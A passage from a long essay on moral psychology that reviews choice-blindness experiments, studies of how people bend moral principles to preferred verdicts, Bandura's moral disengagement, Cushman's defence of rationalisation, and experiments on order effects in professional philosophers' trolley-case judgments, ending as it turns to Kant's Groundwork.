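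The first page had a slip of paper glued lightly onto it. Participants rated the statements on the slip, which covered reversed versions of the same statements. When they folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second one, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they later turned back, their ratings were where they had left them, but beside the reversed statements. A participant who had put an 8 beside a statement that a form of surveillance ought to be forbidden now saw that 8 beside a statement that it ought to be permitted.

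The experimenter asked each participant to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. The trick had reversed two of the three. The experimenter summed up each position to make clear what the rating implied, but never argued with it. People who noticed a change usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and finally showed how the trick worked. If a participant then claimed to have felt that something was wrong, and could point out the altered statement, the experimenters counted that as a detection too.

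| | General principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed at the time | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Claimed afterwards to have noticed | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Total detected | 44.4% | 50.0% |

Even on this generous count, participants missed about half of the changes, and 69% missed at least one of their two. They did have views on the questions. The experimenters left out answers at the midpoint, which the trick could not reverse, and the average unnoticed change was 4.4 points, equivalent to moving an answer from 2.8 to 7.2.

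Many participants then argued for the view they had just rejected. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged where on the scale each speaker stood. Fifty-three percent of the participants argued for the reverse of their original opinion in at least one case, clearly enough for all three raters to agree. The strength of their arguments also matched the altered answer. People whose mild agreement had been changed to mild disagreement argued mildly against the statement, and people with extreme answers who missed the change argued strongly for the other extreme.

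The best predictor of whether participants noticed a change was how extreme their answer was, but they still missed 31.4% of changes to answers at the ends of the scale. Part of this effect may come from the trick itself, since it turns a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Among politically active people, those who answered about current issues noticed changes more often than those who answered about principles. Age, gender, time spent on the survey and how strong people thought their moral opinions were made no difference.

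These explanations are rationalisations in the strict sense, because a reason for permitting surveillance cannot have led someone to say that it should be forbidden. Some of the principles also separated the main moral frameworks. One contrasted following society's rules with weighing the consequences of one's actions, so a participant could endorse something close to utilitarianism and defend its opposite a few minutes later.

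The implications for the reasons people give for opinions they really hold are less clear. The Lund researchers have found no clear differences between the explanations people give for false answers and for real ones, and they suggest that people may make up all such explanations in the same way. But made-up explanations could resemble genuine ones even if most explanations of real answers are genuine. The questions also matter, because someone who has weighed privacy against security before answering has both considerations in mind. If her own form wrongly shows that she favoured security, she can sincerely mention terrorism. She is mistaken about her verdict, though it is usually sensible to trust a record in one's own handwriting, and she hasn't invented a concern she never had.

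The results are also awkward for Haidt, even though they look like a striking case of post hoc reasoning. As Hall and colleagues note, if a quick moral feeling produces the judgment, the reversed statement should have felt wrong when the participant read it aloud. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* tested a similar prediction. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong and later read some of the descriptions again, with the opposite answer attached. Half saw the false answer with the description, and half saw it only after reading. The second group had time to form the intuition afresh and, if Haidt is right, should have rejected the false answer more often, but the groups did not differ. Haidt could reply that intuitions about many of these acts are weak. It would be more surprising if people who had condemned Julie and Mark accepted a record of having approved.

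### Replications, and whether the new views last

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure with political opinions in Argentina, shortly before the 2015 presidential election. Three trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires and altered 131 answers, of which the participants noticed 40%. In an online version, a program altered 4,848 answers, and participants kept 55% of the altered answers when given the chance to change them.

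Online participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their unaltered answers, even when they did not correct them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, and it may be the faint sense of wrongness that an intuitionist would expect. However, the program placed every altered answer near the middle of the scale, and people tend to be less sure of moderate opinions anyway.

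After the questions, the experimenters told the Argentine participants that their answers put them closer to the politician they opposed. Feedback like this had changed some people's voting intentions in an earlier Swedish study, but none of the 56 people in Buenos Aires who had chosen a candidate switched. Online, 5% switched, which was not significantly different from the 3.9% in a control group whose answers nobody had altered. Some of the people in Buenos Aires explained that they had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. The second explanation may be a rationalisation, but if so, it protected a view they already held. It may therefore be easy to mislead people about single issues but much harder to change a commitment that organises their politics.

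In Sweden, Pärnamets reports a somewhat higher rate of detection: 118 people who each had three altered political answers corrected 58.4% of them.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the induced opinions last. At Lund University, 140 people took a political survey on a tablet that secretly moved two of their answers across the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm where they stood, and the other half also had to explain why. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers told them about the altered answers only after the final rating.

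Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers, and their opinions on those questions hardly changed afterwards. When they accepted an altered answer, their opinions shifted towards it. A few minutes later, the shift was about 22 points larger on a 100-point scale than for corrected answers, and after a week it was about 13 points larger. By then, participants' opinions were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones for 41% of accepted answers, compared with 10% of corrected answers and 12% of unaltered ones.

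Giving reasons made the shift about 10 points larger. This comparison has a weakness, because it covers only the answers that participants accepted, and people who accept a false answer after having to explain it may hold weaker opinions than those who accept it without explaining. But Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. There, people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking corrected more answers, but politically involved people did not.

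The finding complicates the comparison between a person defending a moral view and a lawyer defending a client, because these participants convinced themselves with their own arguments. Suppose a man explains on Monday why he favours state control of schools, although he had opposed it, and a week later he supports it partly because of what he told the experimenter. His reason was a rationalisation on Monday, but it now helps cause his view. Someone could therefore change his mind by refuting it, and his opinion would pass the test of responsiveness to reasons despite its origin.

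### Principles that change with the victim

Outside the laboratory, people often have a verdict they would prefer to reach. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) mention American conservatives who refused to sacrifice embryos for medical research, whatever lives it might save, yet defended civilian deaths in Iraq as justified by a greater good. Many liberals had supported intervention in Bosnia but opposed the invasion of Iraq on the principle that the United States should not interfere in other countries.

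There may be good reasons to treat these cases differently, so the researchers looked for a detail that people themselves consider irrelevant. They asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm one person for the greater good. 38% thought the victim's age should make no difference, compared with 87% for race and 87% for nationality. Liberals and conservatives did not differ reliably on this.

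In the first experiment, 88 students read a version of Footbridge in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half the students, the man was "Tyrone Payton" and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, the man was "Chip Ellsworth III" and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated whether the act was justified and moral. They also rated how far they agreed with general principles, such as never killing innocent people even if the net result is better. The researchers combined the answers into one score for how far each person endorsed consequentialism.

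The second experiment removed the two orchestras, so that only the victim's name differed between versions. In its scenario, a badly injured man who will die anyway is on an overcrowded lifeboat, and someone must decide whether to throw him off to save the others. In the third experiment, 38 students read both trolley cases, one after the other. The fourth, from the early years of the Iraq war, described an attack whose planners foresaw but did not intend the deaths of innocent civilians. In one version, American forces attacked insurgent leaders and killed Iraqi civilians, and in the other, Iraqi insurgents attacked American military leaders and killed American civilians.

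In the table, a negative number means people endorsed the sacrifice less when the victim was Tyrone, or when the victims were American. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the change of victim made no difference. The estimates are for people somewhat to the left and right of the average participant. Most of the samples leaned left, so the "conservatives" in the race experiments were often fairly moderate.

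| Experiment | Participants | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, one version each | 88 | −.40 (*p* = .002) | .01 (*p* = .93) |
| Lifeboat | 176 | −.19 (*p* = .02) | .05 (*p* = .54) |
| Trolley, both versions in turn | 38 | −.43 (*p* = .05) | .25 (*p* = .24) |
| Civilians in war | 144 | .16 (*p* = .24) | −.35 (*p* = .01) |

So liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, and conservatives were more willing to accept Iraqi deaths than American deaths. When the researchers asked 80 of the lifeboat participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92% said no.

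The experiment with both trolley cases is the most revealing, because people who judged both treated Tyrone and Chip almost alike. Their two scores correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 gave exactly the same score twice. Liberals who read about Tyrone first rejected sacrificing him and then rejected sacrificing Chip too, while those who read about Chip first were more favourable to the sacrifice in both cases. All 38 wrote that race should not count. They appear to have chosen a principle for a reason they would disown, and then felt bound by it. This kind of order effect, which also occurs among professional philosophers, is hard to explain if the principle has no influence on people's judgements.

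The evidence for the first half of that account is weaker than the reported statistics make it look. The analysis seems to have counted each person's two scores as separate observations. Since the second score was nearly a copy of the first, this makes the sample look twice as large as it was. If each person were counted once, the effect of starting with Tyrone or Chip would probably not be statistically significant. The first trolley experiment and the lifeboat experiment do not have this problem, but the lifeboat effect is only half as large.

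It is also unclear whether the principles changed at all. The score mixed judgments of the case with judgments of general principles, and Uhlmann and colleagues do not report the two separately. A liberal who gave the same answer in both versions about never killing the innocent, but judged throwing Tyrone more harshly, would still have a lower score. The war experiment has a further problem, because the attackers changed along with the victims. Someone who thought the American campaign was just and the insurgency was not could approve of one attack and condemn the other without giving any weight to the victims' nationality.

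The twelve studies in *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) suggest another reason for the race results. Liberals tend to think that some groups are especially vulnerable to mistreatment, so harming Tyrone may have seemed worse to them. That would make their reaction more understandable, but still inconsistent with their own statement that race is irrelevant.

### The priming experiment and later evidence

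The earlier experiments relied on participants' existing politics. In the last one, the researchers tried to create the preference themselves. Ninety-two students unscrambled eleven sentences. For some students, five of the sentences contained patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal", and for the rest, five contained words such as "diversity" and "equal". They then read about the attack in Iraq. When the victims were Iraqi, students who had seen the patriotic words rated the attack 4.17 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 for the others. When the victims were American, there was no reliable difference. The researchers called this especially convincing evidence that intuition drives moral judgment.

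The result for patriotic words is the weakest in the paper. Each of the four groups had only about 23 students, and the test of whether the words had a different effect in the two scenarios gave *p* = .05, which is at the conventional limit for significance. The method also has a poor record. The researchers cited a 1979 experiment by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, in which people who had unscrambled hostile sentences rated a stranger about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2018, Randy McCarthy, John Skowronski and colleagues published a replication by 22 laboratories, with 5,610 people in the main analysis, and found a difference of 0.08 points. Patriotic words may still affect judgments of war, but a sample of 92 gives little reason to think that they do.

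No direct replication of the race and war experiments appears to exist either. FORRT's *Judgment and Decision Making*, a catalogue of attempts to replicate studies from the journal that published the experiments, has no entry for the paper.

The closest independent test is Voelkel and Brandt's *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (2018). It uses moral foundations theory, which Haidt and others developed after the social intuitionist model. According to this theory, people everywhere draw on at least five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals usually score higher on the first two and conservatives on the other three. Voelkel and Brandt suspected that part of this difference reflects whom people imagine when they answer, so they rewrote the standard questionnaire. In the first experiment, some of the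 542 participants rated the importance of justice for liberals rather than for society, others for conservatives, and others for the middle class.

Liberal participants valued fairness clearly more than conservatives did when the questions were about liberals, but the difference was not significant when the questions were about conservatives. However, the group asked about did not significantly affect how much participants valued care, and conservatives still valued loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals did when the questions were about the middle class. So people on the left and right seem to have somewhat different values, and both apply them more generously to their own side. This experiment and a second one had 958 participants in total, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance, so this is better evidence for a bias towards one's own group than the smaller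 experiments of 2009.

### When moral views change beliefs about facts

The participants in these studies adjusted a moral principle to fit a verdict, but people can also adjust their beliefs about the facts. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (who also worked on the 2009 paper) asked people how wrong an act was regardless of its results, and separately what results they expected. The more immoral people thought the act was, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. This was true of both trolley cases and political disputes such as capital punishment. In the political disputes, the link was stronger among people who felt strongly about the subject or thought they knew a lot about it.

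A correlation like this could also arise because people who expect capital punishment to deter murder come to see it as less wrong. So in their last study, Liu and Ditto gave people one of two essays, which argued that capital punishment is either inherently moral or inherently immoral and didn't mention its consequences. The essays still changed what readers believed about those consequences. Whether executions are just has no obvious bearing on whether they deter anyone, so this is hard to see as a sensible inference.

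This is a problem for Ayer, who expected agreement about the facts to settle many moral disputes. If disapproval makes people expect bad results, the moral dispute is partly causing the factual one. A woman who opposes capital punishment may sincerely say that it does not deter murder and promise to reconsider if someone proves her wrong, but she will still disapprove of it when she examines the proof.

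Beliefs about free will are a more contested example. Cory Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that people believe more strongly in free will when they want to punish someone. Monroe and Ysidron (2021), in *Not so motivated after all?*, tried to replicate this and found no evidence that reading about immoral acts strengthens people's general belief in free will. People did attribute more free will to a particular wrongdoer, but also to someone who behaved strangely or unusually well, which suggests they were reacting to any departure from the norm. Clark and colleagues replied that year with 14 new studies and a review of the older data. They found a modest effect on judgments of particular people and a smaller one on the general belief, and argued that unusual behaviour could not explain their results.

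Political loyalty might shape a person's moral values in the same way. Moral foundations theorists usually assume that values come first and lead people to the left or right. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), using surveys that had questioned the same people more than once. Such surveys let researchers compare people who began with similar moral scores but different politics, and see whether their moral scores later move apart. Researchers can also compare people who began with similar politics but different moral scores, and see whether their politics later move apart. Hatemi and colleagues found consistent evidence that political ideology predicts later moral scores, and concluded that people use moral values to justify politics they already have.

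Prediction over time is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not establish what causes what. If a questionnaire measures moral values less accurately than a simple question measures ideology, ideology will look like the stronger influence even if neither affects the other. The results of Voelkel and Brandt are another reason for caution. One item in the standard questionnaire is about showing love for one's country, which conservatives may like for political reasons. A person who moves to the right could score higher on such items without valuing loyalty any more than before.

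### Why people need a justification at all

The participants in these experiments looked for reasons to support what they preferred, and most of them tried to be consistent. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they give up a conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

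Some psychologists think that rationalisation is less common than the experiments suggest. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, in *Rationalization Is Rare, Reasoning Is Pervasive* (2020), argued that it occurs mainly when people choose between options of similar merit, such as two attractive faces. The Swedish survey could still fit this account, even though forbidding surveillance and permitting it are not similar policies. A person could find the arguments for them about equally good, and participants detected changes to extreme answers more often. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024) found a larger role for reasoning in judgments of cheating than Haidt's model would suggest. Cheating, unlike pushing strangers in front of trolleys, is something most people have encountered and thought about. Experiments with strange or finely balanced cases may therefore exaggerate how often people invent their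 reasons.

The psychologist Albert Bandura accepted that people rationalise a great deal but drew a different conclusion from it. In his theory of moral disengagement, people usually avoid acts that break their own standards because they would condemn themselves afterwards. To do such things without guilt, they have to persuade themselves that the standard does not apply, which someone without moral standards would not need to do. They may tell themselves that the act serves a worthy cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may hold their superiors or the whole group responsible, ignore the damage, blame the victims, or think of the victims as less than human.

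In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, participants supervised a group of people and chose how strong a shock to give them for bad decisions. The shocks were not real. Some participants overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, some overheard it described as an animalistic, rotten bunch, and some heard no description. Participants gave the strongest shocks to the group described as animalistic and the weakest to the group described as perceptive, which shows that a degrading description can make people crueller. Thirty years later, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo surveyed staff at three American prisons with death rows. Those who carried out executions were the most likely to dehumanise the condemned and to deny personal responsibility, and those who comforted the families were the least likely. The survey cannot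 show whether the work produced these attitudes or attracted people who already had them.

On Bandura's theory, a principle restrains people only to the extent that they lack excuses for setting it aside. It restrained the students who judged Chip's case after Tyrone's, because the two cases were a page apart and no excuse was available. A politician with months between votes on Bosnia and Iraq, and a staff to find differences between the two cases, is much freer. This also suggests that a critic can argue against rationalisation by attacking the excuse rather than defending the principle, which the other person may already accept.

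Fiery Cushman makes a bolder defence in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). He agrees that people invent these reasons, but argues that the habits, instincts and social norms that really caused the behaviour often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. For example, a cook might soak kidney beans overnight and throw away the water because her grandmother always did. When a guest asks why, she says the water must be bad for you. This was not her reason, as she had never thought about it, but raw kidney beans do contain a toxin, and some of it passes into the water. She can now use her new belief to plan other meals, which she could not do with the habit alone. Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction for this reason.

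The same could be true of morality. A manager who has always felt uneasy about promoting friends may say, when asked why, that the rest of the staff would stop trusting her decisions. Even if she has only just thought of this reason, it may be why the norm is worth having, and she can also use it to decide what to do when a cousin applies for a job.

The main objection is that a rationalisation can be no better than the behaviour it explains. A landlord who turns away members of some minority out of habit may decide that they must be bad at paying rent, and can then use this false belief to justify new kinds of discrimination. The Swedish experiments are an even clearer case, because the behaviour was not the participants' own. A program had placed the mark at random on the wrong side of the scale, so it contained no information, but participants who gave reasons for it shifted their views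 further towards it. Cushman can reply that nobody tampers with people's answers in ordinary life, and that a process can be useful overall even if it sometimes goes wrong. But the landlord cannot tell by introspection whether it has gone wrong in his case.

The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn objects that much rationalisation does not have the purpose Cushman gives it. People often rationalise after doing something that makes them look foolish or wicked, and they adopt whatever belief restores their good opinion of themselves. The new belief may help them keep going, but it need not contain any truth about the world.

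A rationalisation can still be correct, and sometimes people can check it directly. The cook could have the water analysed, and the landlord could compare his tenants' payments. No similar measurement can test a claim that an act is wrong in itself. People can only compare the claim with their other moral judgments, some of which may also have begun as rationalisations.

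## Whether moral philosophers' principles follow their judgments about trolley cases

Most people who defend a swapped survey answer have never tried to work out a principle on the subject. Moral philosophers are trained to state principles exactly, test them against counterexamples and notice when two of their judgments conflict, and many of them teach the trolley cases every year. They should be the people most likely to reason from principles to cases, so they are a hard test for the claim that everyone makes moral judgments first and finds arguments for them afterwards.

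Researchers can't easily observe whether a philosopher's principle or verdict came first. But they can change the verdict using something unrelated to the principle, and then ask about the principle. The order in which a person reads the cases is useful for this because it has no bearing on whether pushing a man off a bridge is worse than diverting a trolley.

### The first experiment

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who later defended rationalisation as a useful fiction, gave pairs of cases to philosophers with graduate degrees, academics from other fields, and people without an advanced degree. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table gives the share who gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating.

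| | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| People without an advanced degree | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

In every group, opinions about Footbridge were firmer than opinions about Switch. People who had just condemned the push in Footbridge tended to condemn the diversion in Switch as well, while those who had first approved of the diversion mostly still condemned the push, and so rated the two cases differently. The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as everyone else.

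Near the end, the questionnaire asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect. The experimenters counted "worse" as accepting the doctrine of double effect. Every participant had judged the same cases by then, but 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Footbridge first (*p* = .02).

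The experiment also included cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and another who hits a girl, and the order of these cases affected the answers too. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were reversed. For those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, concluded that philosophical skill in cases like these is largely "skill in choosing principles to rationalize" verdicts that have the same causes as anyone else's.

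Many philosophers would see nothing wrong with judging particular cases first and then looking for a principle that explains the judgments, much as a scientist looks for a law that fits her observations. When a reader raised this point, Schwitzgebel agreed that a principle someone adopts afterwards may be true, and that she may even defend it soundly. He objected that the verdicts depended on something the philosophers themselves would call irrelevant, and that this error then carried over into the principle.

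The evidence was uneven even in this first experiment. Philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck also shifted with reading order, but their views on whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions did not. Among non-philosophers, only views on the principle about acts and omissions shifted.

### The second experiment, with time to reflect

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds over the first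 case, twice as long as the rest.

Everyone judged Switch. Half also judged a version of Footbridge, and the other half judged a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim onto the track. The lever removes the push, but the rescue still depends on the victim's body stopping the vehicle, so the doctrine of double effect treats the two cases alike.

Reading order again affected ratings of Switch most. On a scale where 7 was the worst rating and 4 was neutral, Switch averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. When Switch came first, 24% of people rated it and the push equally, compared with 45% when it came second. For Switch and the drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics. People who had to reflect were more likely to see a difference between the cases, but reading order affected them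 just as much.

Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The order made a bigger difference to the specialists' ratings, but with only 99 specialists in this comparison, that could be due to chance. Nothing suggests that their judgments were more stable than the other philosophers'. Philosophers were also no less affected by the order if they were familiar with the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

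The participants also faced a choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous as an example of framing, in which the wording of the options affects people's answers. A disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second story, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first story they read described the options in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when that story described the same options in terms of people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

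David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be reasonable, because people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second story, but answers there were closer to an even split.

However, the result that matters most for the question of rationalisation did not recur. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first, and 62% when it came second. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the first experiment's 16-point shift, and its margin of error excludes a shift that large. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the conditions had changed. The framing stories came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, half the participants had to reflect, and there were no cases about moral luck. A third of the philosophers knew of earlier research on how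 philosophers respond to these cases. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect still occurs under those conditions.

The results for another principle were mixed. The questionnaire asked whether, when helping several people requires harming one, it is better, worse or the same to do it in a personal, face-to-face way. Reading order did not significantly affect the answers, but the choice of cases affected philosophers' answers. Of the philosophers who had read about the drop, 32% said the personal way was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no reliable difference. The philosophers may have been adjusting the principle to fit their dislike of the push, but this was one significant result among several tests, and most philosophers in both groups said the two ways were the same.

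The second experiment therefore counts against the simple view that philosophers' principles follow their verdicts, but it doesn't support the opposite view that their verdicts follow their principles. A philosopher who derived her verdicts from the doctrine of double effect would rate the push as worse than the diversion in either order, and a utilitarian who counted only the deaths would rate them equally in either order. The order of the cases changed philosophers' verdicts but not their endorsement of the doctrine, so at least some of them must have judged the cases without applying it.

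Philosophers' theories are related to their verdicts, though. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes data that Cushman and Schwitzgebel collected from 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who called themselves consequentialists were more likely than deontologists to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. The respondents may have reached their verdicts by applying a theory, or chosen a theory because it matched verdicts they already had.

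### Whether the questionnaires test expertise

The usual response to findings like these is the expertise defence. Its supporters say that professional philosophers judge imaginary cases better than untrained people do, just as physicists have better intuitions about motion. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini distinguishes two versions of this defence. Philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or they might have equally unreliable intuitions but use them better, for example by refusing to build a theory on a judgment they feel unsure about.

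Regina Rini's main objection to the 2012 experiment is that philosophers know the cases too well. You would expect someone who has taught Switch for twenty years to repeat her usual answer, whatever she read a minute earlier, so the effect of reading order on philosophers is puzzling. Rini's possible explanations include that some participants may not have been real experts, and that some may not have paid attention. Others may never have formed a view until they had to choose an answer on the questionnaire. In a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only 48% simply accepted or rejected turning the trolley, while the rest leaned one way or gave some other answer.

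The fourth explanation is that some philosophers' opinions change from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks only this one could threaten the practice of philosophy, and only if the philosophers don't notice, since someone who knows that she wavers about a case can avoid relying on it. Rini also stresses that reading order affected a minority, about a third of the ethics specialists even where the effect on the doctrine was largest. That figure is a minimum, though, because it is the difference between two groups, and any philosophers whom the order pushed the opposite way would have cancelled out some of the others.

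Schwitzgebel replied with the results of the second experiment, which he and Cushman had designed partly to address these objections. The philosophers who claimed a stable opinion shifted as much as those who did not, so they apparently could not tell that their opinions were unstable. Rini answered that academics may be reluctant to describe their professional opinions as unstable, and that "stable" can mean different things to different people. She would prefer to question the same philosophers at two separate times, and only about judgments that they use in their work and consider reliable.

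Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, argues that the questionnaires leave out what philosophers are trained to do. Philosophers normally consider a case to test a hypothesis, with similar cases in mind and colleagues ready to object, but a questionnaire gives them only two stories and no hypothesis. Kauppinen also explains the order effect more charitably. Reading Footbridge first draws attention to the reason against harming people without their consent, and reading Switch first draws attention to the reason for saving more lives. Both are good reasons, so philosophers err only in how much weight they give each one, and they can correct this by comparing a wider range of cases.

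This is plausible, but as Rini pointed out to Kauppinen, a philosopher is often best placed to think about a case when she has a theory at stake, which is also when she is most likely to be biased. We learn little about this kind of bias from order effects. Nietzsche accused philosophers of defending what they wanted to believe, and having just read Footbridge doesn't make anyone want the doctrine of double effect to be false. Colleagues who first read the cases in different orders can also correct one another, but if they all prefer the same conclusion, discussion may only make them more confident.

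### Other biases, and where philosophers did better

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one of their stories, a man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five people. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noises, in a question that mentioned either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. A version of the disease problem affected both groups.

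Laypeople showed four of the five biases and philosophers showed three, by a looser statistical standard. Neither group reliably judged an act differently when it was their own rather than a stranger's, although Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich had reported this bias in philosophers in 2013. The philosophers' advantage in the shark story is tentative. One of the researchers acknowledged that it would not stay significant after correcting for the number of tests, but still expected it to replicate. Across all five stories, the biases were somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

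Horvath's *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (2022) reviews the other experiments on experts. Philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople when answering different versions of a question about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users a lifetime of pleasant but artificial experiences. Still, 29% of the philosophers answered inconsistently.

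Ethicists did worse in an experiment by Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer, which used a version of Footbridge with nine people on the track. Of the ethicists who read this version first, 32% accepted pushing one person to their death to save the nine. Of those who first read a longer version with four more options, including dropping two people through a trapdoor, 55% accepted the push in the ordinary version. The order had no significant effect on laypeople. Kauppinen suggests that the push looks better beside a similar option that kills two, but that option was no longer available when these ethicists judged the ordinary version.

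Horvath concludes that philosophers' supposed expertise in intuition is largely a myth, and compares philosophers with chess players. Reading order influences how chess masters solve problems, but one study found no such influence on grandmasters, who have had prompt and reliable feedback on thousands of positions. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers receive enough feedback on their intuitions too. They certainly hear from colleagues who disagree, but this feedback may be less reliable than losing a chess game, because colleagues may misjudge Switch in the same way.

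Horvath would like philosophers always to argue for their verdicts about cases, even when they have strong intuitions. Others could then examine the reasons, though those reasons might not be what produced the verdict. In an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki, arguments for and against a verdict had no significant effect on whether people accepted it. But the case was about knowledge, so moral arguments may work differently.

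### How ethics professors behave

A person can accept a principle on a questionnaire without having to act on it. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust therefore studied whether ethics professors behave differently from other professors. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) reports their survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The survey covered eight issues, including voting, charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. For some of these, Schwitzgebel and Rust could compare what respondents said with what they did.

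Ethicists had stricter views on some issues but did not clearly behave better on any. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students, and all three groups answered about 60% of them.

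In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel checked academic library catalogues. Recent ethics books of the kind that mainly professors and advanced students borrow were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This is weaker evidence about professors, because nobody knows who took the books.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on most issues. The exception was meat, where ethicists had stricter views and reported eating less.

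In the American figures, 60% of ethicists condemned eating meat and 37% had eaten it. These could in principle have been different people, so the figures do not prove that ethicists are hypocrites. The comparison with other philosophers is more informative, because ethicists condemned meat more often but were no less likely to have eaten it. This is a problem for the view that philosophers choose principles to excuse their own habits. If they did, ethicists who ate as much meat as their colleagues should have been just as tolerant of it. The result would not surprise an externalist about moral motivation. An internalist can say that the ethicists' judgments did motivate them, but not enough to change what they ate.

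It is harder to say whether studying ethics affects conduct. Rini leaves the studies of behaviour out of her discussion of expertise because they depend on further assumptions about how knowledge relates to behaviour. The professors also chose their own field. Perhaps people who find it difficult to behave well are drawn to ethics, and would behave worse without it. Or perhaps reflection affects rare and difficult decisions, such as whether to report a colleague's misconduct, but has little effect on routine ones, such as whether to answer an email. To separate the effect of studying ethics from the character of those who choose it, researchers have to randomly assign people to study it, as they have done with classes on the ethics of eating meat.

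## Kant's derivation of duty, and the charge that it rationalises emotion

Many philosophers accept principles such as double effect because the principles fit their judgments about cases. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant tried instead to find the supreme principle of morality and establish it by reason alone. If he succeeded, at least one moral framework is more than a defence of attitudes people already had. Joshua Greene thinks Kant first felt that certain acts were wrong and then built a theory that condemned them.

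### How Kant reached his principle

Kant thought that a moral law must hold for every rational being, whatever that being wants. He therefore could not base the law on sympathy, because some people have little of it and nobody has it all the time, or on observations of human nature, because they show only what people do and want.

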